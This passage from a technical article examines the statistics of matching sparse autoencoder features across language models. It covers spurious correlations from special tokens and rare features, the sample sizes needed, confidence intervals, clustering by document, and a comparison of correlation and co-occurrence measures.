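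In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found 62 such features, which fired almost exclusively on the beginning-of-sequence marker and helped reconstruct the dominant direction. Only 3 percent of them had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in a dictionary trained from another random seed. Matching by activation would instead give almost every one of them a near-perfect score with almost every such feature in the other dictionary. The features do fire on nearly the same tokens, but we can't tell from that which feature corresponds to which, or whether any do.

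Leaving out the first token of each text would deal with this group. Doing so reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 percent, because that model also has massive activations at other positions.

Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a fixed length, can distort correlations even more if researchers leave them in. Suppose 4,500 of 22,500 positions are padding, and two features fire on all of them and also on 45 real tokens each, with no real token in common. If all the activations are equally strong, the features' correlation is 0.99. Both features are rare in the text, firing on 0.25 percent of the real tokens, but each fires 4,545 times in the sample. Delisle and Tan exclude padding from their SAE training data.

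Lan and colleagues noticed bad pairings of this sort and tested the effect of removing them. They trained two SAEs from different seeds on a one-layer model trained on children's stories and paired the features by activation correlation on 64,000 tokens. They computed SVCCA, a score for how well two sets of decoder directions line up after a suitable linear transformation. With all 9,930 pairs, the score was 0.73. Removing the pairs whose features responded most strongly to periods or padding raised it to 0.94. As a control, they instead removed pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens, and the score stayed at 0.73.

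This suggests that the features in many pairs fired on the same tokens but held different places among the other features. The control is weaker than it looks, because seven random tokens are probably the top tokens of far fewer features than periods and padding are. It shows that removing some pairs at random tokens doesn't help, but it doesn't test removing a group as large as the one at periods and padding. Lan and colleagues then excluded a longer list of tokens, including spaces, line breaks and other punctuation.

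### Inputs that set off thousands of features

The most extreme case on record comes from Nanda (2023), *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, which repeated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model. Neither a special token nor a repeated passage caused the correlation in this case. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens, and about 60 percent of the features formed a separate cluster with firing rates below 1 in 10,000. These features did not seem interpretable, and removing them lowered the SAE's recovery of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions only from 92 to 91 percent.

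Nanda then compared the encoder directions of these features. For 97.5 percent of them, the cosine similarity with the cluster's average direction was above 0.95, so thousands of features were detecting nearly the same thing. On one input that was extreme in that direction, 95 percent of the cluster (about 9,300 features) fired at once. But their decoder directions had little in common, so the features contributed different things to the reconstruction when they fired.

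Suppose two dictionaries each have such a cluster, both clusters respond to the same input, and that input is the only one in the sample that activates them. One token then produces about 87 million perfectly correlated pairs, compared with the 119 from independent placement. If the sample contains several such inputs, features with lower thresholds fire on more of them than features with higher thresholds, but their activation strengths rise and fall together, so the correlations can remain high. Requiring a minimum number of firings would remove most of the cluster in a small sample and much less of it in a large one. At the end of training, most of these features fired on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, or 30 to 100 times in a sample of 1 million.

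It is less certain whether clusters in different models would respond to the same inputs. Nanda trained a second SAE on the same model from a different random seed, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96. He took this to suggest that the direction reflects something about the model, but Bricken and colleagues had concluded that their own cluster of extremely rare features was an artifact of SAE training.

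A reader of Nanda's post suggested an explanation that fits both views. Features that contribute nothing useful are under pressure to fire as rarely as possible. For a given model and body of text, there may be one direction along which almost no input lies far enough out to make a feature fire, and all the useless features would drift towards it. That direction would depend on the model's activations, so it would recur from seed to seed without representing a concept. When Nanda prevented the features from using the original direction, a new cluster formed along another one, as expected under this explanation. But the reader also expected such features to fire less and less often during training, and Nanda had seen their firing rates drift upwards after about 1.6 billion tokens. That trend is hard to interpret because his training code also reset any feature with a firing rate below 1 in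 100,000.

Not every dictionary has a cluster this large. In the one that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 292 of 4,096 features (7 percent) belonged to the extremely rare group. They excluded these and another 168 that never fired. When Nanda used the same settings on a two-layer model, he found few extremely rare features, though others never fired. Anyone matching dictionaries should therefore check for the cluster. One sign of it is a single token on which an implausible number of features fire.

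### Matches that are true but trivial

Some perfect correlations between rare features reflect real matches. If both dictionaries have a feature for the word "glacier" and the word occurs once in the sample, both features fire once, on the same token, and *r* is 1. But two unrelated features that each happened to fire only on that token would also have an *r* of 1, so this sample is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

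Features that respond to a single word or token are well documented. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched for them among 3.9 million features from six models by examining the 20 tokens on which each feature was most active. A feature qualified if at least 60 percent of these tokens were forms of one word, the word was complete rather than a fragment, and the feature's second strongest activation was at most 70 percent of its strongest. In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, 91 percent of them in the first layer.

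The number of such features depends heavily on the definition. Dropping the requirement of a complete word raises the count for GPT-2 small from 364 to 4,227. For Llama Scope, the search by activations found almost none, but a search for features whose decoder directions point towards the model's representation of a token found 2,872. Dooms and Wilhelm used an even looser criterion. They fed tokens to GPT-2 small one at a time, recorded which features responded, and estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a widely used set of SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. For common pairs of tokens, their estimate is almost 70 percent. These features may also respond to other things, so the figures do not conflict with those of Cho and colleagues, but token identity appears to account for a good part of what many dictionaries represent.

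Many of the true matches also fall in the frequency range where chance matches are a problem. About two thirds of the single-token features of Cho and colleagues are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency. In English, a word at rank 1,000 makes up very roughly 1 in 10,000 words, and one at rank 10,000 about 1 in 100,000. A feature for such a word would fire about twice in 22,500 tokens at best, and often not at all. A list of single-firing pairs with a correlation of 1 therefore probably mixes word detectors with chance matches.

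More text can distinguish real matches from accidental ones. A researcher can collect passages in which "glacier" appears in different contexts and run both models on them. Two features for the word will fire together each time, while two that matched by accident will not. The *PLOS ONE* feature of Bricken and colleagues is an example of a match that persists over a large sample. Its correlation with its counterpart in the other model was 0.98 over 41 million tokens, which included about 8,000 firings. Both features also raised the probability of the full stop that comes next in citations, although their effects on the other tokens in the vocabulary were unrelated.

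Even a well-established match of this kind is weak evidence about what two models have learned. Both models receive the same tokens, so each has access to the current token's identity from the start. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their model with randomly shuffled weights. The SAE still produced many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature", but its other features made little sense. Two models with random weights could therefore have perfectly matching features for "nature" without having learned anything about language.

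Trained models can still use these features. Cho and colleagues removed single-token features from the activations of trained models and measured how much the probability assigned to the corresponding token fell. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, it fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features. A match between two single-token features can therefore reflect something both models use, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this, since it would be just as high if neither model had been trained.

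## How many tokens a feature needs

Two unrelated features that coincide on one token will almost never coincide on the next, so more text exposes most chance matches. How much more depends on how often the features fire. If a feature's firings are rare and independent, its firing count in a sample follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *N* × *p*:

$$P(n) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\,\lambda^n}{n!}$$

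In the earlier example, with a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a sample of 30,000 tokens, λ is 0.3, which gives the 74 percent chance that the feature does not fire in the sample.

At counts this low, a researcher cannot estimate a feature's firing rate well enough to tell rare features from extremely rare ones. If a feature fires once in 30,000 tokens, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its rate runs from 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 5,400. If it never fires in those 30,000 tokens, its rate may still be as high as 1 in 10,000, since the upper limit after zero firings in *N* tokens is about 3/*N*.

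### From firings to tokens

Let *q* be the true share of feature A's firings on which feature B also fires. Each firing of A is then a trial with two outcomes, and the natural estimate of *q* is *k*/*n*. A single trial has variance *q*(1 − *q*), and averaging *n* independent trials divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

The sample length does not appear in this formula. It matters only because a longer sample contains more firings. Solving for *n* and dividing by the firing rate gives the number of tokens:

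$$N = \frac{n}{p} = \frac{q(1-q)}{p\;\mathrm{SE}^2}$$

For a true share of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.05, the number of firings needed is *n* = 0.16/0.0025 = 64. A cutoff of 0.7 is then two standard errors below the true share, which is about the smallest margin one would want before calling the pair a match. If the feature fires on 1 in 10,000 tokens, 64 firings take 640,000 tokens. At 1 in a million, they take 64 million.

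| Firing rate | Expected firings in 30,000 tokens | Tokens for 10 firings | Tokens for 64 firings (SE 0.05) | Tokens for 256 firings (SE 0.025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 10,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 100,000 | 640,000 | 2.56 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 1 million | 6.4 million | 25.6 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03 | 10 million | 64 million | 256 million |
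| 1 in 10 million | 0.003 | 100 million | 640 million | 2.56 billion |

An average feature in the wider Llama Scope dictionaries fires on about 1 in 2,600 tokens, so it takes roughly 170,000 tokens to observe 64 firings. For an average feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, it takes more than 7 million.

The token numbers in the table give the desired number of firings only on average. When the expected count is 64, the actual count falls between 48 and 80 in about 95 percent of samples. A researcher who wants a 95 percent chance of at least 64 firings should plan for an expected count of about 78. If the true share could be anything, the safe number of firings is 100, because the standard error is largest at a share of 0.5.

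The phi coefficient is slightly easier to estimate than the share because it uses the firings of both features. If both fire equally often, its standard error is √(1 − *q*/2) times that of the share. When phi is 0.8, 39 firings of each feature are then enough for a standard error of 0.05.

Correlations that use activation strengths usually need more text. One example is the share of A's summed squared activations that falls on tokens where B fires. If B's firing does not depend on how strongly A fires, the standard error has the same formula, with the effective firing count in place of *n*. With exponentially distributed strengths, the effective count is about a sixth of the actual one, so the requirement rises from 64 firings to about 380. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens needs about 38 million tokens to reach that count.

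All of this applies to pairs that really do fire together. For unrelated pairs, the standard deviation of the correlation over *N* tokens is about 1/√*N* at any firing rate, so a study of many correlations near zero needs a long sample even if its features fire often. Levinson compared the average size of phi across SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on 5 million tokens and called the scan underpowered, although the average feature would have fired about 7,600 times. Over 5 million tokens, a single near-zero phi has a standard deviation of 0.00045, which is larger than the difference of 0.00017 he had found between two SAEs for GPT-2 large.

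### What perfect agreement proves

If B fires on every one of A's *n* firings, the estimated share is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even when *n* is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bar likewise has zero width when a language model answers every question on a small benchmark correctly.

The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, avoids this by asking which true shares are compatible with the result. If the true share is *q*, then *n* co-firings out of *n* have probability *q*<sup>n</sup>. The lower end of the 95 percent interval is the share at which this probability is 2.5 percent:

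$$q_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

If A has fired once and B fired with it, the lower bound on the share of A's tokens where B fires is 0.025, so B could fire on as few as one in forty of them. If B fires every time A does, 6 firings of A are enough to rule out a share of 0.5, and 11 are enough to rule out 0.7.

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals both give higher bounds at small counts. The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation, with the variance calculated at each candidate share rather than at the estimate. The Bayesian interval here assumes that, before seeing the data, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

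| Firings, all shared | Exact lower bound | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Bayesian intervals. They simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions, drawing true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each interval contained the true accuracy. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to as often as intended, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

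For feature matching, the exact interval is the safer choice at low counts. For nearly all pairs of features A and B, the true share of A's firings that coincide with B is close to zero, whereas accuracies may be spread fairly evenly. If the true share is 0.1 and A fires once, there is a 10 percent chance that B fires too, in which case the Wilson interval starts at 0.21, above the true share. The exact interval has at least 95 percent coverage whatever the true share is.

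Even the exact bound holds only if the researcher chose the pair before looking at the data. A best match is picked from thousands of candidates after looking. If none of 16,384 candidates has a true share above *q*, the chance that at least one of them agrees on all *n* firings is at most 16,384 × *q*<sup>n</sup>. Setting this limit to 2.5 percent and solving for *q* lowers the bound from 0.69 to 0.26 after 10 firings, and from 0.94 to 0.80 after 60. This correction is cautious, but ten perfect firings are still much weaker evidence when the pair was found by searching.

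### Why Fisher's interval and the bootstrap fail

The textbook interval for a Pearson correlation is Fisher's. It converts *r* to a new scale, adds and subtracts a margin that depends only on *N*, and converts the ends back:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

Fisher's interval works well when both series are normally distributed. Suppose, though, that in 22,500 tokens one feature fires on two tokens and another fires on only one of those two. Their phi is 0.71, and Fisher's interval runs from 0.70 to 0.71. The interval is this narrow, even though the features fired together only once, because the method counts the 22,498 tokens on which neither fired as evidence of how well the two agree.

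Fisher's interval also fails at higher counts. For the pair in the two-by-two table, with 100 firings each and a standard error of about 0.03, the interval runs from 0.799 to 0.801. An interval that narrow would contain the true value in only about 2 percent of samples. More text doesn't fix this, because the true error and Fisher's margin shrink at the same pace. For a phi of 0.8 between features that both fire at rate *p*, the margin is too small by a factor of 0.86/√*p*, which is 86 at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 860 at 1 in a million.

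Replacing *N* with the firing count corrects the formula only roughly. For the pair with 100 firings each, it gives a standard error of 0.037 instead of 0.031, which is tolerable. But the result is nearly 40 percent too small at a true phi of 0.95, and the formula gives no finite value when the observed correlation is exactly 1.

The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It draws *N* tokens from the sample with replacement, recomputes the correlation, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. When two features each fire once, on the same token, about 37 percent of the new samples omit that token and the correlation is undefined. The other samples include it at least once and give a correlation of exactly 1, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1.

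The same happens when ten equally strong firings all coincide, because resampling can only repeat agreements and disagreements already in the data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals on small benchmarks contained the true accuracy too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples each.

The bootstrap is more useful when one strong activation dominates a correlation. The two features described earlier each fire weakly on 49 tokens where the other does not fire, and very strongly on one token they share. Their correlation is 0.98, but it drops to about zero in the 37 percent of resamples that omit the shared token. The resulting interval, from about 0 to 0.99, is a clear warning that the correlation depends on one token.

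### Several firings in one document

So far each firing has counted as a separate piece of evidence. In real text, a feature often fires several times in one document, and B tends to co-fire either on all of these firings or on none. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

where *m* is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the sample size by *D* gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Here the clusters are documents, the observations are A's firings, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes (B fires or does not) are within a document.

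Suppose A fires 60 times, 5 times in each of 12 documents, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 60 firings provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. If B fires on all 60, the lower bound on the true share is about 0.77 rather than 0.94. To estimate a share of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05, the researcher would need about 270 firings instead of 64.

The loss can be large even when ρ is modest. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, studied 8,808 patients from 73 medical practices. Whether a patient's creatinine test was on time had a within-practice correlation of 0.288, the highest of their 112 variables. They report a standard error of 3.1 percentage points for the percentage of timely tests, which is what about 170 independent patients would give.

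Unequal clusters make matters worse. The educational guide suggests using the average cluster size when sizes vary little and the largest one as a conservative choice. For firings the difference can be decisive. If 49 of A's 60 firings fall in one document and the other 11 in separate documents, the average is still 5 per document, and the formula still gives an equivalent of 14 firings. The exact calculation replaces *m* by the average over firings rather than over documents:

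$$m^* = \frac{\sum_d m_d^2}{\sum_d m_d} = \frac{49^2 + 11}{60} \approx 40$$

The design effect is then about 32, and the 60 firings are worth about two.

Clustering also makes a feature less likely to appear in the sample. A feature that fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens, always in bursts of five, has 0.06 bursts on average in a sample of 30,000 tokens. It therefore doesn't fire in 94 percent of samples, compared with 74 percent if its firings were independent. When it does fire, its count is usually 5, which looks like stronger evidence than a single firing but comes from one passage.

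Linguists have met the same problem with words. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* reports that assuming words occur independently makes large numbers of them look unexpectedly frequent. One of its remedies is to model the spacing between each word's occurrences. Many SAE features respond to particular words, so their firings are unevenly spaced too.

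The design effect depends on ρ, which is unknown and hard to estimate well from a handful of documents. The cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1, so that only the number of documents counts. Twelve documents in perfect agreement then give a lower bound of 0.74. This assumption can be too pessimistic, because A's firings may cluster while B's responses to them remain nearly independent, for example if A fires on a word that recurs in a document and B responds to each occurrence separately.

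### Resampling documents and splitting the sample

A bootstrap over documents accounts for clustering without an estimate of ρ. The researcher draws whole documents with replacement and recomputes the correlation for each resample. A burst of firings within a document is then included or left out as a unit, which widens the interval. Duplicate documents should count as one, or a licence notice that appears twenty times will be treated as twenty independent observations.

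Resampling documents takes little compute for a shortlist of pairs. The Pearson correlation depends only on the number of tokens and the sums of *a*, *b*, *a*², *b*² and *ab*, so it is enough to store these six numbers for each document and add them up in each resample. Documents in which neither feature fires contribute only their token count.

Resampling documents does not fix the bootstrap's other weakness, though. If the features agree perfectly in every document, every resample gives a correlation near 1, and the exact bound with the number of documents as *n* better reflects the uncertainty. Intervals for clustered data are also unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with several questions per text passage and found that the standard clustered correction gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples. Of the methods they tried, only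 a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage throughout.

Resampling a chosen pair does not correct for the search that produced it. A direct correction is to divide the documents into two halves, find each feature's best match in the first half, and measure that pair's correlation in the second. The search favours chance coincidences in the first half, but the second half plays no part in the choice, so the drop between the two correlations estimates how much of the original score came from selection. Swapping the halves gives a second estimate and shows whether the same partner is chosen again.

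Chance matches rarely pass this test. In the earlier example with 22,500 tokens, 119 perfect pairs were expected by chance. If every feature in these pairs fired exactly once in a second sample of the same length, the expected number of pairs that coincide again would be 0.005.

Splitting the sample leaves each half with only half the firings, which raises the standard error by about 40 percent. Very rare features often cannot be tested this way. If firings are independent, a feature with ten expected firings in the whole sample fires in both halves 99 percent of the time, while one with 0.3 expected firings does so only 2 percent of the time. A researcher should record features that do not fire in both halves as untested, since silence in the second half neither confirms nor contradicts a feature's match.

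The halves must also differ in content. If both contain the same boilerplate text or special tokens, a false match at those positions will reappear in the second half at full strength. Splitting by document and removing duplicates deals with the boilerplate, but special tokens have to be left out of both halves.

### Covering more text at lower cost

Storing every activation becomes impractical as the sample grows. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used 100 million tokens to correlate individual neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Storing the activations of two of their medium-sized models, with 98,304 neurons each, would take about 39 terabytes at two bytes per value.

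They avoided this by processing the text in batches and keeping only running totals: a mean and a sum of squares for each neuron, and a sum of products for each pair. These totals yield the exact correlations. Memory use depends on the number of pairs, not on the number of tokens, *N*. For two dictionaries of 16,384 features, the table of products has 268 million entries and takes about 1 gigabyte at four bytes each.

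The updates take even less compute with SAE features, because a product is zero unless both features fire. If each SAE has 50 active features on a token, only 2,500 of the 268 million products are nonzero. Most of the remaining compute goes to running the two models. In a sample of 100 million tokens, any feature that fires more than about once per 1.6 million tokens is expected to fire at least 64 times, although clustered firings raise the number of tokens needed.

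For still rarer features, looking for text where they fire can take less compute. A researcher might search a large corpus for a word that A seems to respond to, or run only the first model over the corpus and pass the documents where A fires to the second. Filtering with the first model saves the most compute when the second model is much larger.

If the selected documents are all those in which A fires, or a random sample of them, the estimated share of A's firings on which B co-fires is unbiased. The share in the other direction is not, because the selection leaves out documents in which B fires without A. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 firings of each feature, no more than one of each per document. They co-fire on 500 tokens, and their other firings are all in different documents. Phi is 0.5. In the 1,000 documents where A fires, B fires only 500 times, always together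 with A, and phi rises to

$$\frac{500}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 500}} \approx 0.71$$

The selection alone has turned a mediocre match into one that passes a threshold of 0.7.

Reweighting removes the bias, provided the researcher also samples the rest of the corpus. Each document gets a weight of one divided by its probability of selection, which multiplies its contribution to the token count and to every sum in the correlation. In the example, the second model could process all 1,000 documents where A fires, with weight 1, and a random 1% of the other 99,000, with weight 100. The second group would contain about 5 of B's 500 separate firings. Weighted by 100, they would count as about 500, and phi would return to about 0.5. The second model would process 1,990 documents instead of 100,000.

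Sampling only some of the remaining documents makes the estimate less precise. B now has 505 observed firings, 500 with weight 1 and 5 with weight 100, so those 5 carry half of the total weight. The effective firing count is (500 + 500)²/(500 + 5 × 100²), or about 20. The estimate of B's total firing count therefore has a relative error of about 22 percent, and this error alone gives phi a standard error of about 0.06. Sampling more of the remaining documents reduces the error.

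Weighting cannot correct for documents that had no chance of selection. If A responds to glaciers and icebergs but the researcher collects only passages containing the word "glacier", the result describes how the two features behave in those passages. Selecting the passages on which A is most active causes a similar problem. The two features may agree on those passages but differ on the weak firings that make up most of their activity, which the sample would leave out.

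## Pearson, rank and co-activation measures compared

A researcher could replace the Pearson correlation with a measure that might handle rare events better, instead of running more text. Linguists who study word pairs, neuroscientists who compare the firing of neurons and ecologists who record which species live together have all faced the same problem. In *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022) report about 80 measures for co-occurrence data.

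Four pairs of features, each in a sample of 1,000,000 tokens, bring out the main differences:

- **Single-firing pair:** each feature fires once, on the same token.
- **80-of-100 pair:** each feature fires 100 times, and 80 of these firings are shared.
- **Dominant-activation pair:** each feature fires 50 times. They share one token, on which both are 50 times as strong as on any other.
- **Contained pair:** one feature fires 25 times. The other fires on the same 25 tokens and on 75 more.

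All firings are equally strong except in the dominant-activation pair. The Pearson correlations are 1.00, 0.80, 0.98 and 0.50, in that order. Only the 80-of-100 pair provides good evidence that two features nearly coincide, but its correlation is lower than those of two pairs whose features fire together on only one token.

### Spearman and Kendall

Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the activations' ranks. One sorts the *N* tokens by activation, and tied tokens share the average of their positions. For a rare feature, nearly all tokens tie at zero. If the feature fires *n* times, every silent token has the rank (*N* − *n* + 1)/2, while the firings take the top *n* ranks. The distance between a firing and the silent tokens therefore lies between

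$$\frac{N-n+1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{N+n-1}{2}$$

If a feature fires on 100 of a million tokens, its weakest firing ranks 499,950.5 places above the silent tokens, which are tied, and its strongest ranks 500,049.5 places above them. These distances differ by only 0.02 percent, so the ranks take practically two values, one for silence and one for firing. The Pearson correlation of two such series is phi, so Spearman's correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, is almost exactly phi for rare features.

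In the ten-token example, where the features fire on 20 and 30 percent of tokens, Spearman's correlation is 0.86 and phi is 0.76. After adding 990 tokens on which neither feature fires, they are nearly equal, at 0.817 and 0.816.

Kendall's tau-b compares tokens two at a time. Let *C* be the number of token pairs that both features put in the same order, *D* the number they put in opposite orders, and *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> the numbers of token pairs on which each feature's activations differ. Then

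$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{U_A\,U_B}}$$

If each feature's firings are all equally strong, tau-b equals phi. For rare features, the two remain nearly equal even when strengths vary, because strength matters only in pairs of tokens where the feature fires on both. A feature that fires on 100 of a million tokens has only 4,950 such pairs, compared with about 100 million pairs in which it fires on one token and not the other.

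Both rank measures lower the correlation of the dominant-activation pair from 0.98 to 0.02. Neither changes the perfect correlation of the single-firing pair, because both features still rank highest on the same token. Since the result is phi, a researcher can compute it from the counts without sorting.

A drawback of Spearman correlation is that it gives faint firings as much weight as strong ones. Suppose two features both fire with strength 10 on the same 20 tokens, and each also fires with strength 1 on 80 tokens where the other doesn't fire. Their Pearson correlation is 0.96 and their Spearman correlation is 0.20. If the faint firings are noise, the Pearson correlation describes the pair better.

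### Logarithms, caps and partial samples

A compromise is to replace each activation *a* with log(1 + *a*) before computing the Pearson correlation. This shrinks strong activations but keeps their order and leaves zeros at zero. For the dominant-activation pair, with strengths of 50 and 1, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.40.

Unlike the ordinary Pearson correlation, this result depends on the unit. The correlation would be 0.97 if the same activations were 100 times smaller and 0.06 if they were 100 times larger. SAE activations have no natural unit, because their size depends on how the training code scaled its inputs. Dividing each feature's activations by its median firing strength beforehand makes the results comparable.

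Capping activations has a similar effect. A cap at five times the median firing strength gives the dominant-activation pair a correlation of 0.34, and a cap at the median gives 0.02, the same as phi. The median must be computed over firings alone, because the features fire on only 0.005 percent of tokens. Even the 99.99th percentile over all tokens is zero, so capping each feature there would set every activation of this pair to zero.

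If two features each fire only once, and on the same token, their correlation is 1. An increasing transformation that keeps zeros at zero doesn't change this, because each feature still has only one nonzero value.

Another option is to compute the Pearson correlation only on tokens where both features fire. This measures whether their strengths rise and fall together, and it can distinguish cases that are hard to tell apart using the full correlation. In the earlier example of two features that fire on the same tokens with independent strengths, the correlation falls from about 0.5 to about zero. But this measure ignores every token where only one feature fires, so two features could have a correlation of 1 even if both fire on just 10 tokens and only one fires on another 10,000.

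Correlating activation strengths only on tokens where both features fire leaves few data points. With one co-firing the correlation is undefined, and with two it is always 1 or −1 unless the strengths are tied. If the strengths are unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation still exceeds 0.7 a quarter of the time with three co-firings, and about 1 percent of the time with ten. The measure is useful as a second step, once a pair has shown many co-firings and few tokens where only one feature fires.

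Keeping only the tokens on which *at least one* feature fires gives misleading results. For the 80-of-100 pair, 120 tokens remain. Feature B fires on all 20 of the tokens where A is silent, which makes the correlation negative (−0.20) even though the two features share four fifths of their firings.

### Deciding what counts as a firing

Co-activation measures use only four numbers: the sample length *N*, the two firing counts and the co-firing count *k*. They therefore need a rule for what counts as a firing. "Above zero" works for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so if the other texts in the batch produce many strong activations, the cutoff rises and weak firings disappear. Shuffling the documents could then change two features' co-firing count.

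Levinson avoided this by using a fixed threshold for each feature, which he calibrated on 5 million tokens. In the comparison, a feature fires if its value before the batch selection exceeds its threshold, whatever else is in the batch. The threshold roughly preserves the feature's firing rate, so it adds about as many firings as it removes.

An average feature in his GPT-2 dictionary fires on 1 in 320 tokens, or more than 15,000 times in the 5 million calibration tokens. A feature that fires on 1 in a million tokens fires about five times in the same run, so its threshold is near its fifth-highest value, and the firing rate that threshold produces on new text could easily be off by half. Rare features need a longer calibration run as well as a longer sample, because otherwise both contain too few firings.

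Thresholds above zero can also improve a comparison by removing faint firings. In the example with 20 shared strong firings and 80 separate faint ones, a threshold between the two strengths raises phi from 0.20 to 1. The threshold also reduces the firings used in the estimate from 100 to 20 per feature.

Setting the threshold relative to a feature's maximum can inflate phi. In the dominant-activation pair, a threshold at 10 percent of the maximum removes every firing except the shared one from both features. This leaves a single-firing pair and raises phi from 0.02 to 1. A threshold relative to the median firing strength avoids this problem.

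### Jaccard, Dice and the overlap coefficient

The simplest co-activation measures relate the co-firing count to the firing counts:

$$J = \frac{k}{n_A+n_B-k}, \qquad \text{Dice} = \frac{2k}{n_A+n_B}, \qquad \text{Overlap} = \frac{k}{\min(n_A,n_B)}$$

Dice is the harmonic mean of the two shares *k*/*n*<sub>A</sub> and *k*/*n*<sub>B</sub>, the approximate phi is their geometric mean, and the overlap coefficient is the larger of the two. The measures therefore always have the same order, from lowest to highest: Jaccard, Dice, phi, overlap. For features with equal firing counts, Dice and phi are nearly equal, and a phi of 0.7 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.54. Switching from phi to Jaccard while keeping the threshold at 0.7 therefore makes the test much stricter.

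The measures differ most on the contained pair, which scores 0.25 on Jaccard, 0.40 on Dice, 0.50 on phi and 1.00 on overlap. The low Jaccard index correctly shows that the two features are not the same, and the overlap of 1.00 correctly shows that one fires only on tokens where the other also fires.

None of these measures depends on *N*, so none corrects for chance. This affects the overlap coefficient most. Suppose a feature fires once and the other dictionary contains 100 unrelated features that each fire independently on 1 percent of tokens. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them fires on the same token, which gives an overlap of 1. The coefficient is safe to use only when the rarer feature has fired enough times.

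Mainali and colleagues object to all three measures because the value expected by chance depends on how common the species are. Two species that each live on 80 of 100 sites must share at least 60 of them, so their Jaccard index cannot fall below 0.6. An index of 0.6 would mean a strong association for two species on 10 sites each. *Statistical analysis of co-occurrence patterns in microbial presence-absence datasets* notes that the standard chance value of 0.33 is correct only if each species is present at half of the sites.

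The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Mainali and colleagues reanalysed records of 1,831 plant species on 16 islands of the Tuscan Archipelago in two periods. The original study used Jaccard and found that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands, contrary to the standard theory. The reanalysis used a measure that adjusts for prevalence and found the opposite relation.

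The Jaccard index expected by chance is close to zero for all rare features. It is about 0.00005 for two independent features that each fire on 1 in 10,000 tokens, compared with about 0.33 for two that each fire on half of all tokens. The objection of Mainali and colleagues therefore applies mainly to dense features, such as those for a token's position in a sentence.

Some comparisons of models use the Jaccard index to measure how similarly two models encode a typical text position, rather than how often two features fire together. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) maps several models into one shared space and trains a single SAE on it. For each of 4,096 text positions, it compares the 32 features active in one model with the 32 active in another. The average index between the four models used in training was 0.59 to 0.61, which corresponds to about 24 shared features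 out of 32. Features that fire often contribute most to this average, and a feature that fires on only one position in the sample has almost no effect on it.

### Correcting for chance

The most direct correction divides the co-firing count by the count expected if the features fired independently. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N k}{n_A\,n_B}$$

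For the 80-of-100 pair, the expected count is 0.01 and the actual count is 8,000 times as large, which gives a PMI of 13.0 bits. For the single-firing pair, the ratio of actual to expected count is a million, which gives 19.9 bits. PMI ranks the pair with the least evidence first because, when two features fire on exactly the same *n* tokens, PMI is log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*n*), so a perfect match scores higher the rarer it is.

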